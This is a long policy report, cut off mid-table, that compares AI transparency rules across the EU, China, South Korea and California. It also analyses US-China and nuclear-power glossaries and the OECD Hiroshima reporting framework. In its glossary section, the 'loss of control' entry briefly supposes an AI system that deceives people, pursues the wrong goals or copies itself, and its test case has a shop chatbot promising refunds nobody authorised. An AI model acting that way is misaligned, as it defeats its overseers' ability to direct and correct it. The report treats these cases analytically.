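China has no general list of high-risk uses like Europe's. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of compulsory registration and testing that grew out of controls on online information. The rules depend mainly on whether a company offers a service to the public and whether the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

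If the Dutch company sold its tool to a Chinese employer for internal use, these rules would probably not apply, and the public would learn nothing. A public recruitment website that ran the same tool would have to tell visitors that it used a recommendation algorithm and explain its basic principles. If it also had to register, the regulator's public list would show the service and the company behind it. The test results would go to the regulator.

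China's privacy law lets job applicants ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse a decision made by software alone. But a recruiter who approves a hiring tool's top five candidates without reading their applications could still claim that a person made the decision.

China also requires providers of public-facing services to label AI-generated content. Since September 2025 they have had to add one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. South Korea also requires labels for generative AI. The EU requires machine-readable marks, and the 2026 amendments gave systems already on sale until 2 December 2026 to add them. These duties are much more alike than the rules on high-risk uses, since a label means roughly the same thing in each country. But they would cover only text that the hiring tool wrote, such as feedback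 to a rejected applicant, and would not require disclosure of how it scored that person.

The table assumes that the Dutch company first sells its tool after December 2027, to a private employer.

| Place | What the public would learn | What an applicant would learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Vendor, purpose, basic logic, countries of sale and instructions for use; not which private employers use it | That the employer uses the tool, and on request an explanation of its role in certain decisions |
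| South Korea | Main points of the vendor's risk management, if the tool is high-impact | Possibly nothing, unless the employer passes on the notice |
| China | Probably nothing | An explanation on request, if the decision counts as automated and has a major effect |

Unlike any of the three, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit, including how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A rejected applicant would probably learn more from those figures than from an EU declaration of conformity.

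### What must the model's developer disclose?

The American developer has separate duties, which depend on its model and not on what customers do with it.

| Document | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model report under California's SB 53 | The public | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
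| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The state does not have to publish it |
| Safety framework and model report under the EU's Code of Practice | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | From the summary, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Model Documentation Form under the EU's Code of Practice | Customers receive part; regulators can request more | Regulators must keep what they receive confidential |
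| Summary of training content under the AI Act | The public | Detail that would reveal trade secrets |

SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases one, listing the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Their safety frameworks must explain how they set risk thresholds, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must review these frameworks every year and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days.

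A developer that redacts these documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Foreign readers can't check the claims themselves, but they know the developer risks a fine if it lies.

The EU's code calls for more detail but keeps more of it from the public. The developer's report to the AI Office describes the model, the tests, the safeguards, and the reasons the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American models, because the US government's hacking tests are classified.

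The Model Documentation Form, from the code's transparency chapter, is closer to a product specification. It marks whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or *downstream providers*, companies such as the Dutch vendor that build products on the model. The vendor would learn which uses the developer permits, what inputs the model accepts, how to integrate it and broadly where the training data came from. The AI Office could also ask how much computation and energy the training took. The code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it.

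China has no equivalent duty to publish a safety framework, though some Chinese developers do so voluntarily. If the Dutch company switched to a Chinese open-weight model, it could inspect the weights but might find much less information about how the developer tested for dangerous abilities.

### Which disclosures are useful abroad?

Lists of high-risk uses are hard to transfer between countries because each depends on other laws. Listing hiring as high-risk has consequences in Europe because the EU has discrimination law, regulators and procedures for showing compliance. A Chinese ministry could copy the word "recruitment" into its own rules without having any of these in place. The lists also depend on what a country permits. Several of the EU's entries on policing and migration apply only where other law allows the use at all.

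A description of a safety practice depends less on the reader's legal system than a description of a high-risk use does. If a developer states that it tested a model's hacking ability with safeguards switched off, and names the tasks and the score, an engineer in Beijing can understand this without knowing Californian law. Chin and colleagues describe this kind of disclosure as a route to interoperability.

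Sheehan makes a similar case for the United States and China. Each country would improve safety for its own reasons while sharing information about some threats and practices. This would not require trust, because experts can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. The experts' judgment would be weaker evidence than a test result, but it could correct an assumption that the other country is doing nothing about safety.

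The hiring tool example supports only part of the argument. Readers in Amsterdam, Seoul and Beijing would understand the developer's SB 53 report, but it would mostly cover catastrophic risks. It would probably not show whether the tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, which an applicant might want to know.

The European instructions for use could help with that question. Suppose they described a test in which the vendor submitted 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's sex, and the average scores differed by less than one point. A Korean official could use this result even if Korean law did not classify the tool as high-impact. So descriptions of practice can be useful abroad for high-risk uses too, provided they cover the relevant harm. Here, the vendor would publish the description only because hiring was on Europe's list of high-risk uses.

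Even a clear description may leave out what matters locally. China's testing standard for generative AI covers discrimination by region and occupation, while New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity. A Dutch test of men's and women's CVs would not show whether the tool disadvantages people from a poor Chinese province. Officials in China could reuse the method but would need different CVs.

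More has to be kept secret about frontier testing than about hiring tools, because explaining how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan suggests sharing a technique when it improves safety far more than capability, for example if it makes a model 25% safer but only 2% more capable. Where the details are too sensitive, governments could discuss their general approach instead, but this would leave them less to compare. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents already overlapped only weakly on disclosure.

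A register of high-risk systems could connect the two kinds of transparency by requiring the name and version of each system's underlying model. Readers could then find the developer's report and see when the model changed. Some vendors would object that their choice of supplier is a trade secret. In that case, the register could show the model only to regulators, who could still find every hiring tool that relied on it if the developer reported a serious fault.

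## How is a shared glossary made, and what can it settle?

A regulator who reads a foreign disclosure or incident report has to know what its terms mean in the country that produced it. The most relevant US-Chinese attempt to explain such terms came from outside government. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two institutions' glossary deals mostly with military AI, but the method would work for safety frameworks too.

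### How Brookings and Tsinghua made their glossary

The experts wanted a glossary because they kept misreading each other. In the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, said that the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely each side could understand the other. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, said that everyone agreed AI's risks needed managing but that they kept getting stuck on what exactly the risks were.

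CISS began by proposing 64 terms and Brookings 42, according to CISS's interim report on their dialogue (2024). CISS (2023) reported that a working group discussed the 25 overlapping entries in September 2023 and planned to release a joint glossary.

The plan then changed. In Munich in February 2024, the teams went through the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared definitions published by each government's own agencies, rather than looking for a "lowest common denominator" that both could accept. This made the work easier because neither team had to give up a definition or invent a policy for its government, but readers get two definitions and have to work out the difference themselves.

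Both lists came out in August 2024. They have the same 26 headings in the same five groups, from weapons to human-machine relations, but each side wrote its own text. The published lists contain no agreed definitions, although CISS had reported in April that 25 terms had achieved "joint interpretation". Neither list is official. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) draws on government documents where it can and states that official policy will supersede its definitions.

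The teams then proposed 20 risk-related terms at their twelfth round, in February 2025, and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its list that March and one more on 20 January 2026. The last was probably "loss of control", because CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), which defines that term, came out the same day.

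There is little evidence that the glossary has changed government policy. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, credited it with the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the experts had agreed on that principle before they published any definitions. The dialogue as a whole may have helped the two governments, but they did not need a glossary to make that statement.

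### Two military terms, word by word

Brookings takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from a Pentagon directive, which describes a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.

CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has an entry under the same heading but no definition. It reproduces passages from a paper that China submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, which argues that governments should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Another entry lists five features of an unacceptable weapon:

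- It can kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any stage of the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It attacks regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and expands its own functions beyond what people predicted.

A drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself, but that its operator can recall, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is not an unacceptable one under the Chinese list, at least if a weapon must have all five features, because someone can stop it. If the two governments promised to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without defining the phrase, American officials might think that China had given up the drone. Chinese officials might think they had given up only a weapon that nobody can switch off, which few armies would want.

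The two entries on "meaningful human control" differ less obviously. Brookings uses a think tank's definition from 2015. It requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the attack is lawful, and that the weapon's makers have tested it and the operators are properly trained. CISS notes that the phrase is not an official military term and interprets it as human confirmation at critical points, such as when verifying a target and just before a strike.

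An operator who presses "confirm" at each of those points without knowing what the target is would satisfy the Chinese wording but not the American one. A well-informed operator who authorises a tested weapon to attack any tank in a certain area for the next hour could satisfy the American wording, but nobody would confirm the individual strikes. The American definition is mainly about the quality of the decision and the Chinese one about its timing, and a good rule would probably need to cover both.

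Other differences matter less. Brookings defines artificial intelligence as an ability of machines, while CISS defines it as the theories, methods, technologies and systems that imitate and extend human intelligence. This difference would probably not change the content of any incident report.

### The nuclear powers' glossary

Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, said that a nuclear precedent had encouraged the teams. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5) had agreed on a glossary despite the sensitivity of the subject.

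In 2008 the US National Academies and a Chinese scientists' group produced a Chinese-English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. Its entry for "active defense" includes a note on how China uses the phrase for its own military strategy. The National Academies credit this project with leading to the governments' glossary. A statement in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026) shows that the five powers had also discussed sharing definitions at an early conference, before they set up a working group.

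The P5 Working Group, led by China, started in 2011 and met in Beijing once a year from 2012 to 2014. It worked by consensus and wrote one definition for each term, in four languages. Its *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) has 227 terms. According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status, does not change the meaning of any term in a treaty or national law, and does not commit any country to a position.

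The five powers agreed most easily on technical subjects. The chapter on non-proliferation takes up 103 pages, much of it on inspections and accounting for nuclear material, where states already had decades of common practice. The chapter on arms control and disarmament takes up ten pages, and its section on strategic policy has a single entry, "nuclear parity". That section leaves out "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "no first use", all among the ideas nuclear powers argue about most.

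Even the agreed entries do not always match across languages. In the English entry, "nuclear stockpile stewardship" is a programme that keeps a country's warheads safe and effective without test explosions, but in the French entry it is labelled in the heading as an American programme.

The group resumed work in 2019. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) has 60 new terms and a new chapter on verification. All five governments submitted it to a treaty review conference in a working paper dated 31 December (P5, 2021). Days later, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, suggested that the five-power talks also cover AI (The Japan Times, 2022).

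The new edition's section on strategic policy has three entries, but still none for "strategic stability". The PIR Center's *Assessing the role of nuclear P5 in ensuring strategic stability* (2022) found that the five powers had no common understanding of that phrase. The review conferences that received the two editions, in 2015 and 2022, both ended without an agreed final document, although nobody could have expected a glossary to prevent that. The project's best result may be that the five governments kept working on it for a decade while relations between some of them became much worse.

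### Allies, standards bodies and testers

The European Union and the United States developed their list of AI terms more openly, by publishing a first edition and asking the public for comments. NIST's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* records that they received 34 contributions, which experts sorted into groups such as changes to existing terms and proposals for new ones. Public comments can reveal mistakes that officials miss. China and the United States could each collect comments at home and exchange the results.

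ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, IEC, publish an AI vocabulary called ISO/IEC 22989. It is useful for a US-China glossary mainly because Chinese experts already use it. CISS relies on it for the stages of an AI system's life, from initial planning to retirement. The American definition, from Brookings, lists five steps, from setting an objective to continuous updating, and leaves out retirement. If a template required logs "throughout the lifecycle", a developer using the American definition might think it could delete them on the day it withdrew a model.

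The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took a simpler approach. Its July 2026 testing guide ends with a single working definition for each of 27 terms. The guide uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise, but a footnote warns that other people often call the first a "benchmark" and the second an "evaluation". Without this note, a foreign official who read that a model had "passed the evaluation" would not know whether it had passed one test or all of them. The network could agree on single definitions partly because evaluators do similar work everywhere and did not have to decide what counts as dangerous for the annex.

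A different problem is that too many vocabularies exist. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, notes that the vocabularies of ISO, NIST, the OECD and others overlap only partly, and that translating between them is slow and leads to errors. It suggests mapping existing terms into a single open glossary and inviting standards bodies to check the result. This is sensible because nobody would have to write new definitions. It would work best if the glossary listed all the competing definitions of a term. If the editors chose one, they would have to settle every dispute themselves, and courts would still apply the definitions in their own laws.

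| Glossary | Who wrote it | Form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5, 2015 and 2022 | Five governments | One agreed definition per term | Few of the most disputed terms |
| EU-US list | Experts on both sides, after public comment | One agreed definition per term | Only allies took part |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | National standards bodies | One agreed definition per term | Few political or legal terms |
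| Testing guide annex | Ten members of the institutes' network | One working definition per term | Only one kind of testing |
| Brookings-Tsinghua | Unofficial experts | Two definitions per term | Readers must find the differences |

### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually say "safety" when they worry about accidents and "security" when they worry about attacks, though not consistently. A translator has to choose between the two, and may choose differently a few lines later. In its text on loss of control, CISS translates *anquan* as "safety" in "safety guardrails" and as "security" in "peace and security".

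CISS's 2024 interim report calls the subject of the dialogue "AI security governance", while the English title of China's main guidance is the AI *Safety* Governance Framework. An American reader could easily think these were separate fields, but the Chinese phrase behind both is probably the same. Translation into Chinese can also hide a difference. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, many people in London and Washington saw the new name as a change of priorities. If a translator used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", Chinese readers would not see any change.

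An ambiguous translation could easily make the answers to a common template misleading. Suppose a form asks each government how many "AI safety incidents" it recorded last year, and the Chinese version uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents use the same word, so a Chinese official could reasonably include every hack of an AI company. If the United States and China each had three serious malfunctions and 40 data thefts, the American official would report three incidents and the Chinese official 43, and a newspaper could wrongly conclude that Chinese AI was fourteen times as dangerous.

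The nuclear powers' glossary distinguishes safety from security by using *anquan* for the first and *anbao* (安保) for the second. This might not work for AI, because Chinese law already uses *anquan* in its terms for cybersecurity and national security. It would be easier to ask officials, on the form, what caused the harm: a malfunction, an attack on the system, or deliberate misuse by someone with access to it. They could then answer without choosing between "safety" and "security".

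### "Super Intelligence" or AI?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue". That term was already in use in China, where Xiao and colleagues had written in June of an "intergovernmental dialogue on AI".

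Two governments can easily hold a meeting that each calls by a different name. Differences in wording matter more for the incident channel, because the White House's fact sheet says it is for "SI incidents" but does not define them. In technical writing, "superintelligence" (SI) usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, but President Trump appears to use it for AI in general.

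Suppose a fairly ordinary AI model runs the cranes at a Chinese port, and a fault drops a container onto an American ship. This is an AI incident under almost any definition, but it is a "super intelligence" (SI) incident only if that term is just a new name for AI. The official on duty should not have to work out which meaning the presidents intended.

The American name may also imply a forecast. The moderator of the January 2025 Brookings webinar observed that the Chinese experts had been more sceptical than the Americans about when, or whether, AI would match human abilities in general. Dong Ting linked this to a Chinese view of intelligence as something that grows through experience and is never complete. AI has advanced a great deal since the webinar, but a Chinese official might still avoid "super intelligence" so as not to endorse an American prediction.

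A short glossary entry could fix most of this by stating that "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese text refer to the same systems, and that neither name implies a view on how capable AI will become. If the governments want the channel to cover only the most capable models, the entry could specify that instead, but they would have to agree on which models those are.

### A model entry

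"Loss of control" would be a good term to start with, since both teams have defined it and several safety frameworks already use it. The table shortens both definitions, but a real entry would print them in full in both languages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Loss of control; 失控 (*shikong*) |
| American definition | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it has the wrong goals, deceives them, or can improve or copy itself. (Brookings; unofficial) |
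| Chinese definition | An AI system does not work towards the goals that people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. (CISS; unofficial) |
| Difference | The Chinese definition also covers a system that works towards the wrong goal while people can still stop it. |
| Test case | A shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop never authorised, and staff switch it off within the hour. Chinese definition: yes. American definition: no. |
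| Legal use | California's SB 53: developers must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. EU Code of Practice: one of four systemic risks. China: described in non-binding guidance. |
| Last checked | Date, and the version of each document |

The test case may be the most useful field, because two careful readers can read both definitions and miss the effect of the word "or", but they will notice if they disagree about the chatbot. The legal field keeps readers from mistaking a think tank's definition for the law. The date matters because CISS based its text partly on version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and version 3.0 came out eight months after CISS published it.

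A full entry would need a second test case about weapons. CISS's examples of loss of control include a model that helps terrorists obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would usually call this misuse, since the model is doing what its user asked. In the English version of the passage, the warning is mistakenly about what could happen "without insufficient management", which is the opposite of the Chinese. Each side should check the other's translation before an entry is final.

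Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the Chinese text, also suggests borrowing two tests from international law on armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds or equips the group and helps organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. By analogy, a company that built an AI agent and planned its work might have overall control of the agent, but not effective control of a hack that nobody ordered. The tests could help decide who is responsible for the hack. They would be less useful for deciding whether anyone can still stop the agent, so they probably belong in a separate glossary entry.

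### What a glossary cannot settle

A glossary can correct a translation and show which events or systems a word covers, but only a legislature or regulator can choose how much harm triggers a legal duty. Brookings calls a risk catastrophic if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, a fifth is more than 65 million people. California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A glossary can show that these two American thresholds for people harmed differ by a factor of more than a million.

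Shared definitions do not change what governments want either. According to CISS, transparency helps people understand how AI systems work but must not harm "national interests". The Brookings entry has no such exception, yet the US government classifies the thresholds in its tests of hacking ability. Even if the two governments defined transparency identically, neither would be likely to publish what it wanted to keep secret.

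A definition also cannot show whether anyone is keeping a promise. The nuclear powers' 2022 glossary defines "de-target" quite clearly as not aiming a state's missile systems at the territory of any other state in peacetime. But crews can aim missiles again quickly, and outsiders cannot easily check where they are aimed. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert who took part in the Brookings webinar, described a similar problem with rules for behaviour in cyberspace. Governments spent a lot of time on the rules but could not easily verify compliance, so they accused one another of breaking them. Lu was more hopeful about AI safety, because it is more technical and no country wants to lose control of its AI.

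### Can agreed words hide disagreement?

A glossary can also do harm if it makes people think they agree when they do not. The P5 entry for "nuclear disarmament" covers the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons, any measure that contributes to it, and the final state itself. A government that has dismantled ten old warheads and a government that demands abolition can both accept this definition. Diplomats sometimes want such wording because it lets everyone sign. In an incident template, it would only postpone the argument until something had gone wrong.

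Parallel entries are the best answer to this objection because they record the disagreement. Dong Ting made this point at the Brookings event, saying that the aim is also to understand "why we define things differently" (quoted in Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*). In a later essay for CISS, Dong argued that defining a risk is a form of power, since whoever persuades others to treat their definition as scientific consensus can shape how the technology develops. Listing both sides' definitions in separate columns keeps either one from becoming the default.

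The format has weaknesses. Either side can write something vague or use its entry to advertise its policy, as CISS arguably did by quoting China's negotiating position on autonomous weapons. Readers may also miss the point of the two columns. For example, Xu's article in the state-owned *China Daily* calls the Brookings-Tsinghua texts a "shared glossary" that provides a "common framework". The table would also no longer be easy to read if it had a column for every country that wants a say.

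The choice of terms can hide disagreement too. If the 25 overlapping terms appeared on both original lists, 39 terms were only on the CISS list and 17 were only on the Brookings list. A term that only one side proposed may be a good sign of what worries that side. Publishing the unmatched terms would take almost no effort.

An AI safety glossary can give some terms a single definition and others parallel entries that show how each government uses the term. Evaluators can probably agree on one definition of "test item" or "refusal", as financial regulators did for many terms in their cyber lexicon. "Loss of control", "catastrophic risk" and "security" should have parallel entries until governments have compared enough real cases to know whether they mean the same thing by them.

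## Do common templates make reports comparable?

Agreed definitions help readers compare two reports only if both cover the same things, which templates are meant to ensure. The largest test so far comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD launched a form on which organisations describe how they apply the code. Companies fill it in rather than governments, but a template for governments would face many of the same design problems.

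### Seven sections and 39 questions

The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections.

| Section | Questions | What organisations describe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they classify risks and test for them |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Safeguards, data quality, privacy and protection of model weights |
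| Transparency | 5 | What they publish about abilities, limits and training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How they oversee risk, train staff and record incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Labels and watermarks |
| Research and investment | 4 | Work on safety and on social or environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Education and projects for the public good |

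Only one of the 39 questions, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, has a yes-or-no field, and the rest have an empty text box. The OECD set no page limit and let each organisation choose whether to write about particular models, the whole company, or both.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may submit a report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot take part. The rule also excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

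According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a reporting organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the inaccuracy.

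### The first 24 reports

The OECD had received 24 reports by late November 2025. Two thirds of them came from Japanese organisations (nine) or American ones (seven). Canadian and German organisations sent two each, and South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania had one apiece. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists reports ranging from 9 pages to 60. Microsoft's was the longest. OpenAI's was 30 pages, Anthropic's was 10, and the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was 14. Length is a poor guide to how carefully an organisation manages risk, since a developer may have published the details elsewhere.

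A bigger obstacle to comparison is that organisations chose to report on different subjects. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about specific models, and one wrote mainly about a specific model. The 24 reports form 276 possible pairs, and both reports take the same approach in only 123 of them (45%). Even two reports that combine company-wide practices with information about specific models can describe quite different models.

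The organisations also answered from different positions. Eight answered mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), while the rest took mixed or other approaches. Several marked questions as "not applicable". A consultancy that trains no models, for example, could reasonably leave a question about training data blank.

### What could the studies show?

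Bogen and colleagues, writing for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society groups, developers and deployers. Most answers in the reports were too general to verify. For example, organisations said they had a privacy policy without explaining how they removed personal details from training data. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

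About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. A company can change the linked page at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not see what the company disclosed in 2025. Large developers with plenty of published material tended to link more, while smaller organisations more often wrote their answers in the form.

The review of the reports is the study's best evidence. The survey is weaker because Bogen and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Their answers can help identify what to fix, but they can't show how common each complaint is. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and also donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study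 came out. Even so, the findings are not flattering to large companies.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, from September 2025, covers 20 organisations and presents its findings as preliminary. It is a useful catalogue of what organisations say they do. In announcing it, the OECD (2025) said that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. That may be true, but the OECD had only the companies' own accounts, and larger firms have more people to write them. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) attributed part of the wide variation in the reports to the form's lack of structure.

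Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese companies and four of them American, and then held a consultation meeting. According to Bogen and colleagues, the organisations had varied reasons for taking part, worried about the trade-off between flexibility and standardisation, and objected to the researchers' proposal to rank or score reports. Because the interviews covered only participants, they can't explain why other organisations stayed away, although Bogen and colleagues did try to reach organisations that had not submitted reports.

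No one checked the reports against what the companies did, or compared companies before and after they filled in the form. The studies are therefore much better evidence about the form's design than about its effect on safety.

### What changed in 2026?

The OECD launched a second version in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had already pledged to use it.

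By late November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports dated October or November, up from 25 in all of 2025. Ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no reports in the first round. This suggests that encouragement from a host government increases participation. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to report but were not yet among the 35.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* starts by asking whether the organisation develops models, builds applications or deploys them, then marks which questions are recommended for each role. It has 31 numbered questions but also more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so it may not take much less time to complete than the previous version. Many questions now have boxes to tick, often with space for an explanation. It also adds questions about AI agents, including what limits organisations place on an agent's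 actions and whether people can interrupt it.

In the new version, organisations know which questions are meant for them, and readers can count answers instead of interpreting essays. Both changes address complaints about the first version. The OECD (2026) calls the resulting information "comparable" in its press release.

Common templates make reports only partly comparable, because some boxes apply to "any" AI technology that an organisation develops or deploys. Suppose two companies each sell 20 AI products. One tests all 20 in an isolated environment and the other tests only one. Both can truthfully tick the same box, and a reader would see no difference unless the companies explained it in the text.

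A small change in the question about agents is more promising. The question includes the option "Not currently implemented", which lets an organisation report a gap plainly. In many of the other lists, an organisation with nothing to tick has to choose "other" or leave the boxes empty, and readers cannot tell whether it left them empty on purpose or overlooked them.

Two OECD papers, *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*, have started to analyse the new reports. These reports will be difficult to compare with those from the first round, even when the same organisation took part in both, because the questions changed.

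### One question, three answers

In the first version, question 1c asked organisations how they test whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. Three large developers answered it in April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives the most concrete example. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. It gave them access to versions of the model at different stages of training and safeguard development. OpenAI also names outside testers of its models, including the American and British institutes, and links to its published results.

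Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a general procedure. People attack a system by hand, software then tries many variations of their attacks, and other AI tools measure how often harmful results occur. The product team usually does the manual red-teaming, but a separate internal team does it if Microsoft considers the product high-risk.

Anthropic (2025) answers with a single sentence that directs readers to a section of its website.

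All three companies answered the question, but a reader cannot tell from the answers which of them tests most thoroughly. OpenAI gave an example, Microsoft a procedure and Anthropic a link. A version with fixed fields would look something like this:

| Field | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-4o; o1 for some outside tests | None named | Link only |
| Time of testing | Over several months before release (GPT-4o) | During development and at other stages | Link only |
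| Who tested | Staff, outside red-teamers, institutes and independent labs | Product team or separate internal team, with some outside experts | Link only |
| Safeguards during the test | Different versions had different safeguards | Not stated | Link only |
| Result | In linked documents | Not stated | Link only |
| Result that would stop a release | Partly covered under another question | Partly covered under another question | Link only |
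| Evidence | Documents on GPT-4o and o1 | A paper on one measurement method; a public red-teaming tool | Link only |

The template's main benefit is that it makes omissions obvious. None of the three answers gives a test result, which is easy to miss in several paragraphs of good prose. The fields also separate the two models in OpenAI's answer, so readers are less likely to assume that every test it mentions was run on GPT-4o. Anthropic's column doesn't indicate how well the company tests, but it shows that readers have to look elsewhere.

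The seven fields would leave out some useful information. Elsewhere in its report, Microsoft describes automated tests in which one AI model plays a hostile user and another judges the conversation, and staff compare the judge's decisions with human ones. An engineer could learn from that description, so the form would still need an optional text box for such details.

Fixed fields can also make answers look more precise than they are. If the form had a field for "languages tested", OpenAI might enter 45, but its answer only shows that the red-teamers spoke 45 languages between them, not that they tested the model in each one. A field for the number of testers would have a similar problem, because a hundred people with an hour each may find fewer problems than five specialists with a month.

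The OECD's own rewrite is broader. Question 2 of the new form lists 17 practices, from internal red-teaming to incident reports, but doesn't separate those used before deployment from those used after. A company that red-teamed its model only after release could tick the same box as one that did so before. The original question was specifically about readiness to leave development. Answers to the new question are easier to count, but they leave out the most important detail, which is whether a practice was used before release.

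A follow-up question recovers some of it by requiring organisations to describe who decides on deployment, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. This question is better than the original because it connects testing to a decision. But the answer is still free text, and a company could describe its general policy without applying it to any particular model.

### Crosswalks for governments that keep their own forms

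Most governments already have forms and guidance that companies follow, and may not want to replace them. A crosswalk lets governments keep these documents and still compare them with another country's.

NIST, the American standards agency, has made crosswalks with Singapore and Japan for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide with 72 outcomes that organisations should aim for. The October 2023 crosswalk with Singapore matches the guide to AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. In 2024, Japan and the United States first compared the main terms in NIST's guide and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, then compared the contents. This order makes sense because a match between two provisions means little if their main words have different meanings.

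To match a row, someone breaks each provision into parts: who must act, what they must do, when, and who receives the result. They then look for a provision with the same parts in the other framework. The row below is a simplified illustration that uses real provisions but does not come from the official crosswalk.

| Part | Singapore's AI Verify | NIST's guide |
|---|---|---|
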